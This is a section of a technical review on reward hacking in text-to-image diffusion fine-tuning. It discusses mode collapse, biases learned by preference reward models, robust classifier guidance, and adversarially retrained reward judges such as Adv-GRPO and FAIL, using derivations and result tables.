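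*GARDO* describes hacked outputs as "adversarial solutions", but its uncertainty measure, U, cannot identify what caused the hack. U is equally high whether a hidden pattern has inflated the score or an ugly picture contains correct text. The paper's examples, legible shop signs over noisy and blurred backgrounds, seem to be the second kind. Together with the January 2026 results, they support the general claim that rewards are imperfect more than the specific claim that generators find adversarial inputs. Of these policy-gradient failures, only the typographic attack clearly depends on a network misjudging something that a person would judge correctly.

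## Collapse and bias that need no adversarial input

Two rival explanations of reward hacking involve no hidden patterns. The first is that the objective favours a generator that draws its highest-scoring picture every time. The second is that reward hacking comes from ordinary tastes that reward models learn from people's choices.

### One best picture for each prompt

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that even a perfect reward model would not prevent hacking, by which they mean a loss of variety. Their proof lets the tuning choose any probability distribution p over images. For a fixed prompt, the task is

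maximise over p: ∫ p(x) r(x) dx, subject to ∫ p(x) dx = 1 and p(x) ≥ 0

A Lagrange multiplier b for the first constraint turns the objective into

∫ p(x) [r(x) − b] dx + b

An image that scores below b lowers the integral, so its probability should be zero. If an image scored above b, adding probability there would raise the expression without limit, so b cannot be lower than the top score. If b were higher than the top score, every image would get zero probability and the total could not be 1. So b equals the top score, and only images that reach it keep any probability. When a single image x* has the top score, the result is a point mass:

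p*(x) = δ(x − x*)

The average score can equal the maximum only if all the probability is on top-scoring images. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal.

The proof also explains why Clark and colleagues could not prevent collapse by randomly disabling units in the aesthetic predictor. Averaging over random choices of disabled units produces another fixed reward, which also has a best image.

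The argument does not depend on errors in r. Even with a perfect reward, r = r*, the optimal generator would draw the same picture every time for a given prompt, though it would be the picture people like best. The lemma alone therefore predicts lost variety but not ugly pictures.

Jena and colleagues conclude that hacking comes from the objective, not from defects in the reward. This is true only under their definition of hacking, because a generator that maximises r* loses nothing in true preference. People who ask for four pictures usually want four different ones, but the reward models score pictures one at a time. Wang and colleagues repeat the point-mass argument in their survey, but list collapse separately from other visual failures.

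The lemma and the adversarial explanation can both apply. If r is r* plus an error, the top-scoring image is likely to be one with a large error in its favour. The objective then makes the pictures converge on that image, and the error explains why it is bad.

### Restoring variety

A KL penalty changes the optimum from a point mass to the original distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), the formula given earlier for *GARDO*. If β is 0.01 and the original generator is equally likely to draw two pictures whose scores differ by 0.1, the tuned generator draws the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as often, which is close to collapse.

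Jena and colleagues tested the penalty with DRaFT-1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, using PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards and eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50. SDXL made good pictures at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours. A stronger pull towards the original model should not ruin a generator, so unstable training probably caused the breakdown. The test also put the penalty at a disadvantage, because the penalty's gradient passed through only the last sampling step, while variety depends mostly on the early steps.

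Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), needs no further training. At each sampling step it mixes the predictions of the original and tuned generators:

γ(t) · f_original + (1 − γ(t)) · f_tuned, where γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

Sampling starts at t = T, where γ is 1 and only the original generator is used. With p = 2, the original still has 75% of the weight halfway through, and the tuned generator has all of it at the end. The original is used first because an early, noisy array can still lead to many different pictures, whereas later steps only refine one.

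To measure variety, they made 50 pictures for each of 40 prompts and compared the spread of image features with that of the original generator. If λᵢ and λᵢ′ are the eigenvalues of the two feature covariances, in order of size, the distance is

Σᵢ (λᵢ − λᵢ′)²

Unlike FID, this measure does not penalize a generator for a style change that shifts all its images equally. AIG gave better trade-offs between reward and variety than a KL penalty or LoRA scaling when PickScore was the reward. Its advantage was smaller with HPSv2.

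In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine pictures from the tuned generator with and without AIG. They favoured AIG for variety and quality, and AIG did not reduce how well the pictures matched the prompt. The study did not compare AIG with the KL penalty or LoRA scaling.

The lemma does not predict the gain in quality. If PickScore and HPSv2 matched true preference, moving away from their maximum should have made individual pictures worse. The votes therefore suggest that the rewards were wrong somewhere, unless voters also judged the quality lower because the nine pictures looked alike. AIG still uses the tuned generator for the last steps, which produce most of the fine detail, so much of the visible damage probably came from earlier steps. Grain too faint to see could still have inflated the scores.

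### The same picture for every prompt

The lemma allows a different best picture for each prompt. But if the reward doesn't depend on the prompt, the same picture is best for every prompt.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024, *PRDP*) showed an early case with the LAION aesthetic score, which is computed without the prompt. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names for 250 rounds of 512 images. The model tuned with DDPO, the policy-gradient method from Black's group, came to produce similar images whatever the animal. This collapse needed no adversarial input, because the score didn't depend on whether the image showed the animal in the prompt.

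PRDP trains the generator on pairs of pictures made for the same prompt. For each picture, it computes the log ratio of the picture's probability under the tuned generator to its probability under the original. It then trains the difference between the two log ratios to match the difference in reward divided by β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. A generator that matched exactly on every pair would be the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. With β = 0.1, the generator still ignored the prompts. When β was raised to 10, it drew the right animals and still had an aesthetic score well above the original's.

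Deng and colleagues also trained a model with DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, using HPSv2 as the reward, and it produced irrelevant images or plain noise. This was not reward hacking, because noisy images are evidence of an exploit only if the score has gone up, and the HPSv2 score on training prompts fell from 0.2685 to 0.2464. The researchers suspect that each prompt came up too rarely to estimate its average score.

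### Tastes learned from people

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied generators that fill in a missing part of a picture in *Follow-Your-Preference++*. For each gap, a generator made 16 versions, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation then trained the generator to produce pictures more like the best and less like the worst. This training never uses the reward gradient, and picking from 16 versions is a poor way to find a pattern that depends on thousands of pixels.

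The choice of reward model still had a visible effect. GPT-4 rated the results from two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, for brightness, composition and colour. It also rated the winning and losing pictures in 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data.

| | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet tuned with HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet tuned with PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
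| FLUX.1 Fill tuned with HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill tuned with PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |
| Winner minus loser, HPSv2 training data | 1.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Winner minus loser, PickScore training data | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 favours bright, intricate and vivid pictures and that PickScore favours the opposite. In the training data, HPSv2's annotators did choose more vivid pictures, but the choices behind PickScore look nearly neutral. The comparison also lacks ratings for the untuned generators, so tuning on PickScore may have brightened the pictures, only less than tuning on HPSv2 did.

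HPSv2's bias toward vivid colour helped FLUX.1 Fill more than BrushNet. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, and tuning with HPSv2 made them garish. The overall score GPT-4 gave them rose only from 79.4 to 79.9, compared with 82.7 after tuning with PickScore. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer pictures, and tuning with HPSv2 raised their score from 83.9 to 84.7, slightly above the 84.2 reached with PickScore. Rewarding vivid colour can therefore improve pictures until they are vivid enough, after which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality falls.

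*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with higher scores from four preference models: PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS. The pattern did not appear in plain CLIP, so the models built on CLIP probably learned it from human choices. It was weaker in ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less weight on personal taste. Some of the evidence comes from edited faces, so differences in edit quality may explain part of the effect.

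Optimisation can amplify such a bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that HPS and ImageReward generally rank images of White people highest. In its experiments, using ReNO to search for starting noise that raised these scores made pictures of diverse people converge towards White ones. A person can see and describe this change, unlike the change to the panda.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

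Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer a third account. They observe that the best acceptable picture for one prompt may score much lower than the best for another. Common methods nevertheless minimise

L(x) = C − Σₖ wₖ rₖ(x)

with the same constant C for all prompts and a weight wₖ for each reward. Where C is above a prompt's ceiling, they argue, training pushes the score past anything an acceptable picture can earn, and hacking follows.

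But C is a constant, so its value doesn't affect the gradient and it cannot cause hacking. A weaker version of the argument holds. The objective has no stopping point, so training keeps pushing the generator toward higher scores even when the only higher-scoring pictures left are bad ones.

One of their baselines does use the ceilings. It minimises the squared distance between each reward and its ceiling for that prompt, which they estimate from 50 pictures, so training stops pushing a reward up once it reaches its ceiling. This baseline's pictures beat the original generator's on all four rewards in 10.8% of cases, compared with 13.4% for ordinary training on a weighted sum. But people preferred the full method to ordinary training 79.6% of the time and to the baseline with ceilings 68.8% of the time, which hints that they would rank the baseline with ceilings above ordinary training.

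For each prompt, the full method finds the pictures that no other picture beats on every reward. It then moves the generator's scores towards the scores of those pictures using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. A vision-language model also checks for damage and removes the reward model it identifies as the cause. The resulting pictures beat the original generator's on all four rewards 17.1% of the time.

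Ba and colleagues also blame weak reward models, meaning those that predict human choices less accurately. Their training log fits this only partly. The two reward models that the checker kept had accuracies of about 88%, but it removed HPS (72.9%) at step 200, before the less accurate CLIP (60.3%) at step 600.

They found that each reward model causes its own kind of damage, regardless of the tuning method. CLIP produces blurred, pixelated textures, while HPS produces oversaturated colours, harsh sharpening and vertical stripes. The saturation is consistent with the bias that Yuan's group found in HPSv2. The stripes look more like a non-semantic feature, since few people would choose a picture for its stripes.

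However, the scores cast doubt on the diagnosis. On one prompt where human experts saw damage from HPS starting at step 200, the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. The score from another reward, ICT, rose from 0.78 to 0.87. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen.

### An oversaturated portrait

Suppose tuning turns a natural-looking portrait of a fisherman into one with orange skin and a bright turquoise sea, and raises its score from 21 to 24.

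The adversarial explanation is that the extra points come from a faint pattern in the pixels, and the strong colours are a side effect or help to carry it. The learned-bias explanation is that the reward model gives points for colour itself, because annotators tended to choose the more vivid of two pictures. The collapse explanation concerns the other portraits, where the generator now draws this same fisherman whatever the starting noise, because he has the highest score.

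| Observation | Adversarial input | Learned bias | Optimal collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only the saturation of the original portrait | little gain in score | most of the gain | no prediction |
| Draw 50 portraits from different starting noise | a recurring texture, but faces can vary | recurring colours, but faces can vary | nearly the same portrait each time |
| Ask people to compare the two portraits | no improvement, or worse | better at first, then too vivid | better, if the reward is accurate |

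The saturation test separates the first two explanations best. Someone would edit the original portrait until its colours matched those of the tuned portrait, then score it again. If it scored 23.7, colour alone would account for 90% of the gain, because a saturation slider adjusts only one value and is very unlikely to produce a coordinated pattern across thousands of pixels. If it scored only 21.3, most of the gain would have come from something else, such as a more attractive face or a faint pattern. Blurring and rescoring could help tell these apart.

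*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tests four aesthetic and preference scorers by changing one attribute within a single image, so that composition cannot explain the result. It reports an inverted-U response, in which the score rises and then falls as the change gets stronger. If a reward model responded to saturation in this way, that response could explain a portrait with saturation near the peak, but not one with saturation far beyond it.

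Bias and adversarial input can overlap. For example, annotators may have preferred slightly richer colours, while the reward model keeps raising the score for colours stronger than any they saw. The score is then wrong for the reason the linearity hypothesis gives, but anyone can see the change in the image.

Checking variety is a separate step that requires generating many portraits. Liang and colleagues report that generators tuned on preference rewards often settle on recurring styles, colours and visual templates, so bias and collapse can easily occur together.

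## Rewards made robust or retrained against the generator

Editing and rescoring a portrait tests one picture at a time. A broader test is to make the reward model more robust, which should reduce hacking if the adversarial explanation is right. The closest controlled experiment uses an older technique, classifier guidance, in which a classifier steers a diffusion model while it draws. The generator's weights stay fixed, and each sampling step moves the noisy image x_t slightly in the direction

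s · ∇ log p(y | x_t, t)

where y is the requested category and s sets the strength.

### One generator, two classifiers

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, steered one diffusion model with two classifiers of the same design. One was an ordinary classifier from earlier work. They trained the other from scratch with adversarial training, which in general solves

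minimise over ω: E[ max L(f_ω(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here ω stands for the classifier's weights and L for its loss. No formula gives the inner maximum, so Kawar and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and scales the total change back to ρ whenever it exceeds ρ. They used at most seven steps and ρ = 0.5, which for a 128-pixel image is on average less than one 8-bit brightness step per colour value. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier misclassified the image, because a full attack on an already noisy image can overwhelm a classifier early in training.

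They then generated 50,000 pictures of ImageNet categories with each kind of guidance. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover.

| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
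| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

The robust classifier gave more realistic but less varied pictures. Guidance from the ordinary classifier helped overall, halving the FID, so there was less damage to repair than Kim and Sim's summary of such work suggests. Each classifier was used at its best guidance strength, s = 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Some of the gain in precision may therefore come from stronger guidance, which usually increases realism and reduces variety.

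People compared 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same category and random seed. More people preferred the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs, and more preferred the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. These results modestly support the adversarial explanation.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

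When Kawar and colleagues plotted the gradients as images, the robust classifier's gradients showed recognisable features of the object, while the ordinary classifier's were much noisier. Researchers call gradients that show such features perceptually aligned gradients.

A linear example shows how adversarial training can produce them. Suppose that feature i averages +μᵢ in one category and −μᵢ in the other, with independent Gaussian variation of size σᵢ. The most accurate weights are

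wᵢ ∝ μᵢ / σᵢ²

If an attacker can add any change of length ρ, the best weights become

wᵢ ∝ μᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ)

where λ is zero without an attacker and grows with ρ.

Suppose an outline has μ = 1 and σ = 1, and a faint texture has μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.01. The two are equally good evidence of the category, but the ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 100, so its gradient is almost entirely texture. For a classifier made robust to attacks of length 0.09, λ is about 0.1 and the weights are 0.91 and 0.10. Its gradient mostly shows the outline, because the attacker can easily reverse the texture but not the outline.

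The same reasoning should apply to a reward model that has learned a faint texture from its training comparisons.

### Random noise instead of worst-case changes

Randomised smoothing is another way to make a network more robust. It replaces a score with its average over noisy copies of the image:

r_σ(x) = E[ r(x + n) ], where n is Gaussian noise of size σ

If the original score always lies between 0 and 1, the slope of the smoothed score cannot exceed 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, however jagged the original score is. But this limit is weak for large images. With σ = 0.25, which is heavy visible noise, a change of length ρ can move the score by at most 1.6ρ. Moving every value of a 224×224 colour image by one brightness step gives ρ = 1.52 and a limit of 2.4, which is more than the score's full range.

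In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) found that smoothing made CLIP's gradients somewhat more meaningful and that adversarial training helped more. They fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder, on attacks of length 1.5, and then used it in existing programs that draw pictures by raising CLIP's score. One of these programs, CLIPDraw, adjusts a set of curves. With ordinary CLIP, it produced nothing meaningful unless it averaged the score over altered views of the drawing, but it drew recognisable subjects without that averaging when it used the robust version.

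### The missing robust preference reward

For a preference model, adversarial training would replace the pairwise loss with its worst case. If people preferred picture a to picture b, the attacker would lower a's score and raise b's:

minimise over ω: E[ max −log σ( r(a + δ_a) − r(b + δ_b) ) ]

Here σ is the logistic function from the pairwise formula. With seven attack steps, each training picture needs up to eight passes through the network instead of one. Close comparisons are also difficult because the attacker can, to first order, shrink the gap between the scores by ρ(‖∇r(a)‖ + ‖∇r(b)‖), which may reverse the order of two similar pictures. The model then has to become less steep, and probably needs more comparisons to learn fine distinctions.

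Fine-tuning can also make the network lose what it learned earlier. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images in batches of 32,768, and Ganz and Elad warned that adversarial training with academic resources could erase much of that learning. They therefore kept the attacks small, trained briefly and froze the text encoder.

A method called FARE avoids the need for labels. It trains a copy of an image encoder h so that attacked images get nearly the same encoding as the original encoder gives to clean ones:

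minimise over h: E[ max ‖h_orig(x) − h(x + δ)‖² ]

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE to CLIP and to DINO, a vision network that learns without captions. It measured how often each encoder agreed with people about which of two pictures looked more like a third. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

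| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| DINO after FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP after FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% |

Accuracy on unattacked images rose here, although making a model robust usually lowers it. On a second dataset, which contains small patches with blur and other damage, the robust DINO was only 23.7% accurate under attack. Judging damage is closer to what an image-quality reward model does, so a robust reward model might be more vulnerable to attack than the table suggests.

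They also started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its encoding matched that of a chosen photograph. This produced adversarial noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable version of the photograph with robust CLIP. The process resembles reward tuning, but without a generator to keep the picture natural.

Nobody seems to have published a human-preference reward built on a robust encoder, which would allow a direct test of the adversarial explanation. FARE makes such a test look practical. PickScore is a scaled inner product of an image encoding and a text encoding. If a FARE version of its image encoder kept every attacked encoding within a distance η of the original clean one, the score could differ from its original clean value by at most η times the scaling constant times the length of the text encoding. Researchers could then tune one generator on each version of PickScore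 and ask people to compare the pictures. Kim and Sim's flattened reward avoids retraining the encoder but leaves the network's weaknesses in place.

### Bad pictures far from any training image

Adversarial training protects a scorer only near its training images, and a tuned generator can produce images much further away. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) therefore combines it with a second kind of training, which starts with random pixels, adjusts them to raise CLIP's own score for a caption, and trains CLIP to score the result below a real photograph with that caption. Ganz and Elad say that adversarial training prevents low scores for good pictures, while the second kind prevents high scores for bad ones, which is the error reward hacking mainly depends on. Pictures made by following the combined model's gradient beat those from CLIPAG by more than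 20 FID points, though the model still scores how well a picture fits its caption, not how much people like it.

A definition from work on language models also covers errors far from the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the reward model ranks one answer above another and a trusted "gold" reward ranks them the other way. Similar answers can meet this test by chance. A stricter version requires an above-average reward and a gold score more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Neither version limits the size of the change, so for images both would include large changes such as an all-red bullfinch as well as small ones such as a faint texture.

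### Retraining PickScore during tuning

*The Image as Its Own Reward* applies retraining to a preference reward. Its method, Adv-GRPO, tunes Stable Diffusion 3 with the policy-gradient updates of Flow-GRPO, and uses reference pictures from Qwen-Image, a different generator. With PickScore as the reward, the loop is:

1. Generate 16 pictures for a prompt and score them.
2. Update the generator to favour the higher-scoring ones.
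3. Compare the average score of the generated pictures with that of the references.
4. If the generated pictures score higher, treat this as a sign of hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder.

The retraining minimises

−E[ log R(x_ref) ] − E[ log(1 − R(x_gen)) ]

which raises the scores of reference pictures and lowers those of the generator's current pictures.

Another version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a later version of DINO. DINOv2 stays frozen, and only a small scoring head on top of it learns to separate reference pictures from generated ones. The head scores features of the whole picture and of randomly chosen patches. The reward gives the whole picture a weight of 0.7 and the patches 0.3. The head takes ten training steps for each step of the generator.

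Twelve expert raters compared the results on image quality, aesthetics and fit to the prompt.

| Adv-GRPO's reward | Compared with | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 70.0% for quality |
| Text accuracy plus similarity to a reference | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | 85.3% for aesthetics |
| DINO with a trained head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | 66.3% for quality, 75.2% for aesthetics |
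| DINO with a trained head | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 93.5% for quality |
| DINO with a trained head | original generator | 72.4% for aesthetics |

The paper's introduction gives the 70.0% figure for aesthetics, but its abstract and results give it for quality. The text-accuracy reward is a fixed rule that can't be retrained, so its row shows the benefit of adding a second reward.

Retraining hardly reduced the PickScore gain. The average rose from 21.70 to 22.82 with Flow-GRPO and to 22.78 with Adv-GRPO, so Adv-GRPO kept 96% of the gain while making pictures that people usually preferred. If most of Flow-GRPO's gain had come from meaningless patterns, and retraining had removed them, the gain should have shrunk more. A simpler reading is that PickScore is insensitive to some of the faults raters noticed, and that the generator learned from the references to avoid them.

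Ordinary training on example pictures, apparently the same references, raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.68, close to the 0.69 reached with the DINO reward. Much of that benchmark gain may therefore come from copying a better generator. But raters still preferred the DINO version to ordinary training more than 70% of the time for both quality and aesthetics, so copying does not explain all of the DINO reward's benefit.

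The Adv-GRPO paper acknowledges that tuning on PickScore still tends to lower image quality and that tuning on text accuracy slightly harms aesthetics. According to its appendix, the generated images outscored the reference images throughout training. By the method's own criterion, this is a sign of hacking, although the plotted curves may show the original PickScore rather than the retrained one.

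### A frozen and a moving judge on FLUX.1-dev

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, compared a frozen judge with one that keeps learning. They tuned FLUX.1-dev to imitate 13,000 pictures collected from Google's Nano Banana Pro. The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-2B, learned to tell these pictures from the generator's. In one set of runs, they trained the judge once and then froze it. In the FAIL method itself, the judge kept training on the generator's latest pictures. The runs in the table passed the judge's gradient back to the generator, as direct reward fine-tuning does. In the last two, a frozen HPSv3 either replaced the judge or worked alongside it.

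| Tuning | HPSv3 | UniGen-Bench (prompt fit) | DPG-Bench (prompt fit) | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 | 3.297 |
| Ordinary training on the 13,000 pictures | 9.28 | 58.22 | 80.34 | 3.306 |
| Frozen judge, 50 steps | 10.18 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 3.341 |
| Frozen judge, 400 steps | 8.90 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 3.256 |
| *FAIL*, 400 steps | 10.82 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 3.394 |
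| HPSv3 gradient alone | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 | 3.425 |
| HPSv3 gradient with *FAIL* | 12.94 | 60.88 | 84.49 | 3.483 |

The frozen judge helped for 50 steps. The score it gave kept rising after that, but by step 400 all four measures had fallen. The judge that kept learning avoided this decline, which is good evidence that retraining reduces hacking. It is weaker evidence of adversarial inputs, because the frozen judge had only learned to tell the expert pictures from those of an earlier generator and could misjudge the new pictures even if they contained no hidden pattern.

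Tuning on HPSv3 alone produced oversaturated colours and unnatural high-frequency artefacts. Ma, Li and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that prompt-following degraded significantly. Prompt-following was worse than in the *FAIL* run, but slightly better than after ordinary training on the expert pictures and much better than in the original generator. UnifiedReward, a held-out score, also rose. The case for calling this reward hacking therefore depends on the artefacts in the example pictures, which did not show up in any of the four scores.

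Adding the learning judge reduced the artefacts and raised HPSv3 further, from 12.21 to 12.94, so a high score did not require the artefacts. Like Kim and Sim's flattening, this remedy raised the score that was being exploited, so it looks partly like better optimisation.

The result changed when the generator learned from scores without gradients. Training on HPSv3 alone then gave an HPSv3 score of 12.56 and a UniGen-Bench score of 61.27. Adding the judge lowered HPSv3 to 11.75 and raised UniGen-Bench to 64.27. These changes are consistent with the judge removing inflated scores, but any competing goal could have the same effect.

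Ma, Shui and colleagues, who made HPSv3, report less reward hacking with it than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. They used DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs only the reward model's scores and not its gradient, so their finding does not conflict with artefacts appearing when a generator is trained by following HPSv3's gradient.

### Generators that exploit the judge

A judge that keeps learning can still have weaknesses. Ma, Li and colleagues tried DINOv3 as the judge and got lower scores than with Qwen3-VL or a judge built from FLUX itself. They attribute this to DINOv3 not taking the prompt as input and to its smaller capacity, which they say makes its gradients easier to exploit. The missing prompt can't fully explain the gap, because with score-only updates, training with DINOv3 reached 64.23 on UniGen-Bench, close to the 64.75 with Qwen3-VL. With gradients, it reached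 only 60.65. This fits the idea that gradients expose weaknesses in a judge, although the researchers did not measure the exploitation directly.

With score-only updates, the generator collapsed after about 450 steps. Excluding pictures that had drifted unusually far from the original generator let training run for 800 steps without collapse.

The DINO version of Adv-GRPO freezes most of the reward model and retrains only the head, which limits what retraining can fix. If a bad picture has the same DINO features as a reference picture, every possible head gives both the same score. Croce and colleagues measured 1.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary DINO features, which suggests that such features are easy to manipulate, though they tested an earlier version of DINO than Adv-GRPO uses.

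Even a judge that can learn anything may only chase the generator from one flaw to another. Suppose that a is the strength of a stripe pattern in the generator's pictures, with negative values for the inverted pattern, and that the references have no stripes. Let the judge's score for stripes be b·a. The generator changes a to raise the score, while the judge changes b to lower the score of the current pictures:

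da/dt = b

db/dt = −a

Then a² + b² stays constant. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, the strength of the stripes, a, grows to 1 while the judge's reward for them, b, falls to zero. The judge then penalises stripes, and the generator removes them but overshoots to the inverted pattern. This cycle repeats, so the pictures never settle even though the judge is always correcting the current flaw.

A penalty on the judge's slope changes the second equation to

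db/dt = −a − λb

For any positive λ, both a and b now shrink to zero. In this simple model, retraining works only with some limit on steepness, which is a reason to combine it with adversarial training, as Ganz and Elad did. A real judge has many more directions to cover, and once the generator stops drawing a flaw, new training pictures no longer include it, so the judge can stop penalising it.

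Fixed checks for known flaws do not have this problem. Ban and colleagues added such checks to their reward for FLUX.2-dev in October 2026. One examines a single picture for garbled text that the prompt did not request. Another compares the tuned generator's picture with one that the frozen original makes from the same prompt, because a drift towards photorealism is hard to detect from a single picture. Each check covers only a flaw that someone has already noticed, so a new exploit can continue until someone spots it and adds a check.
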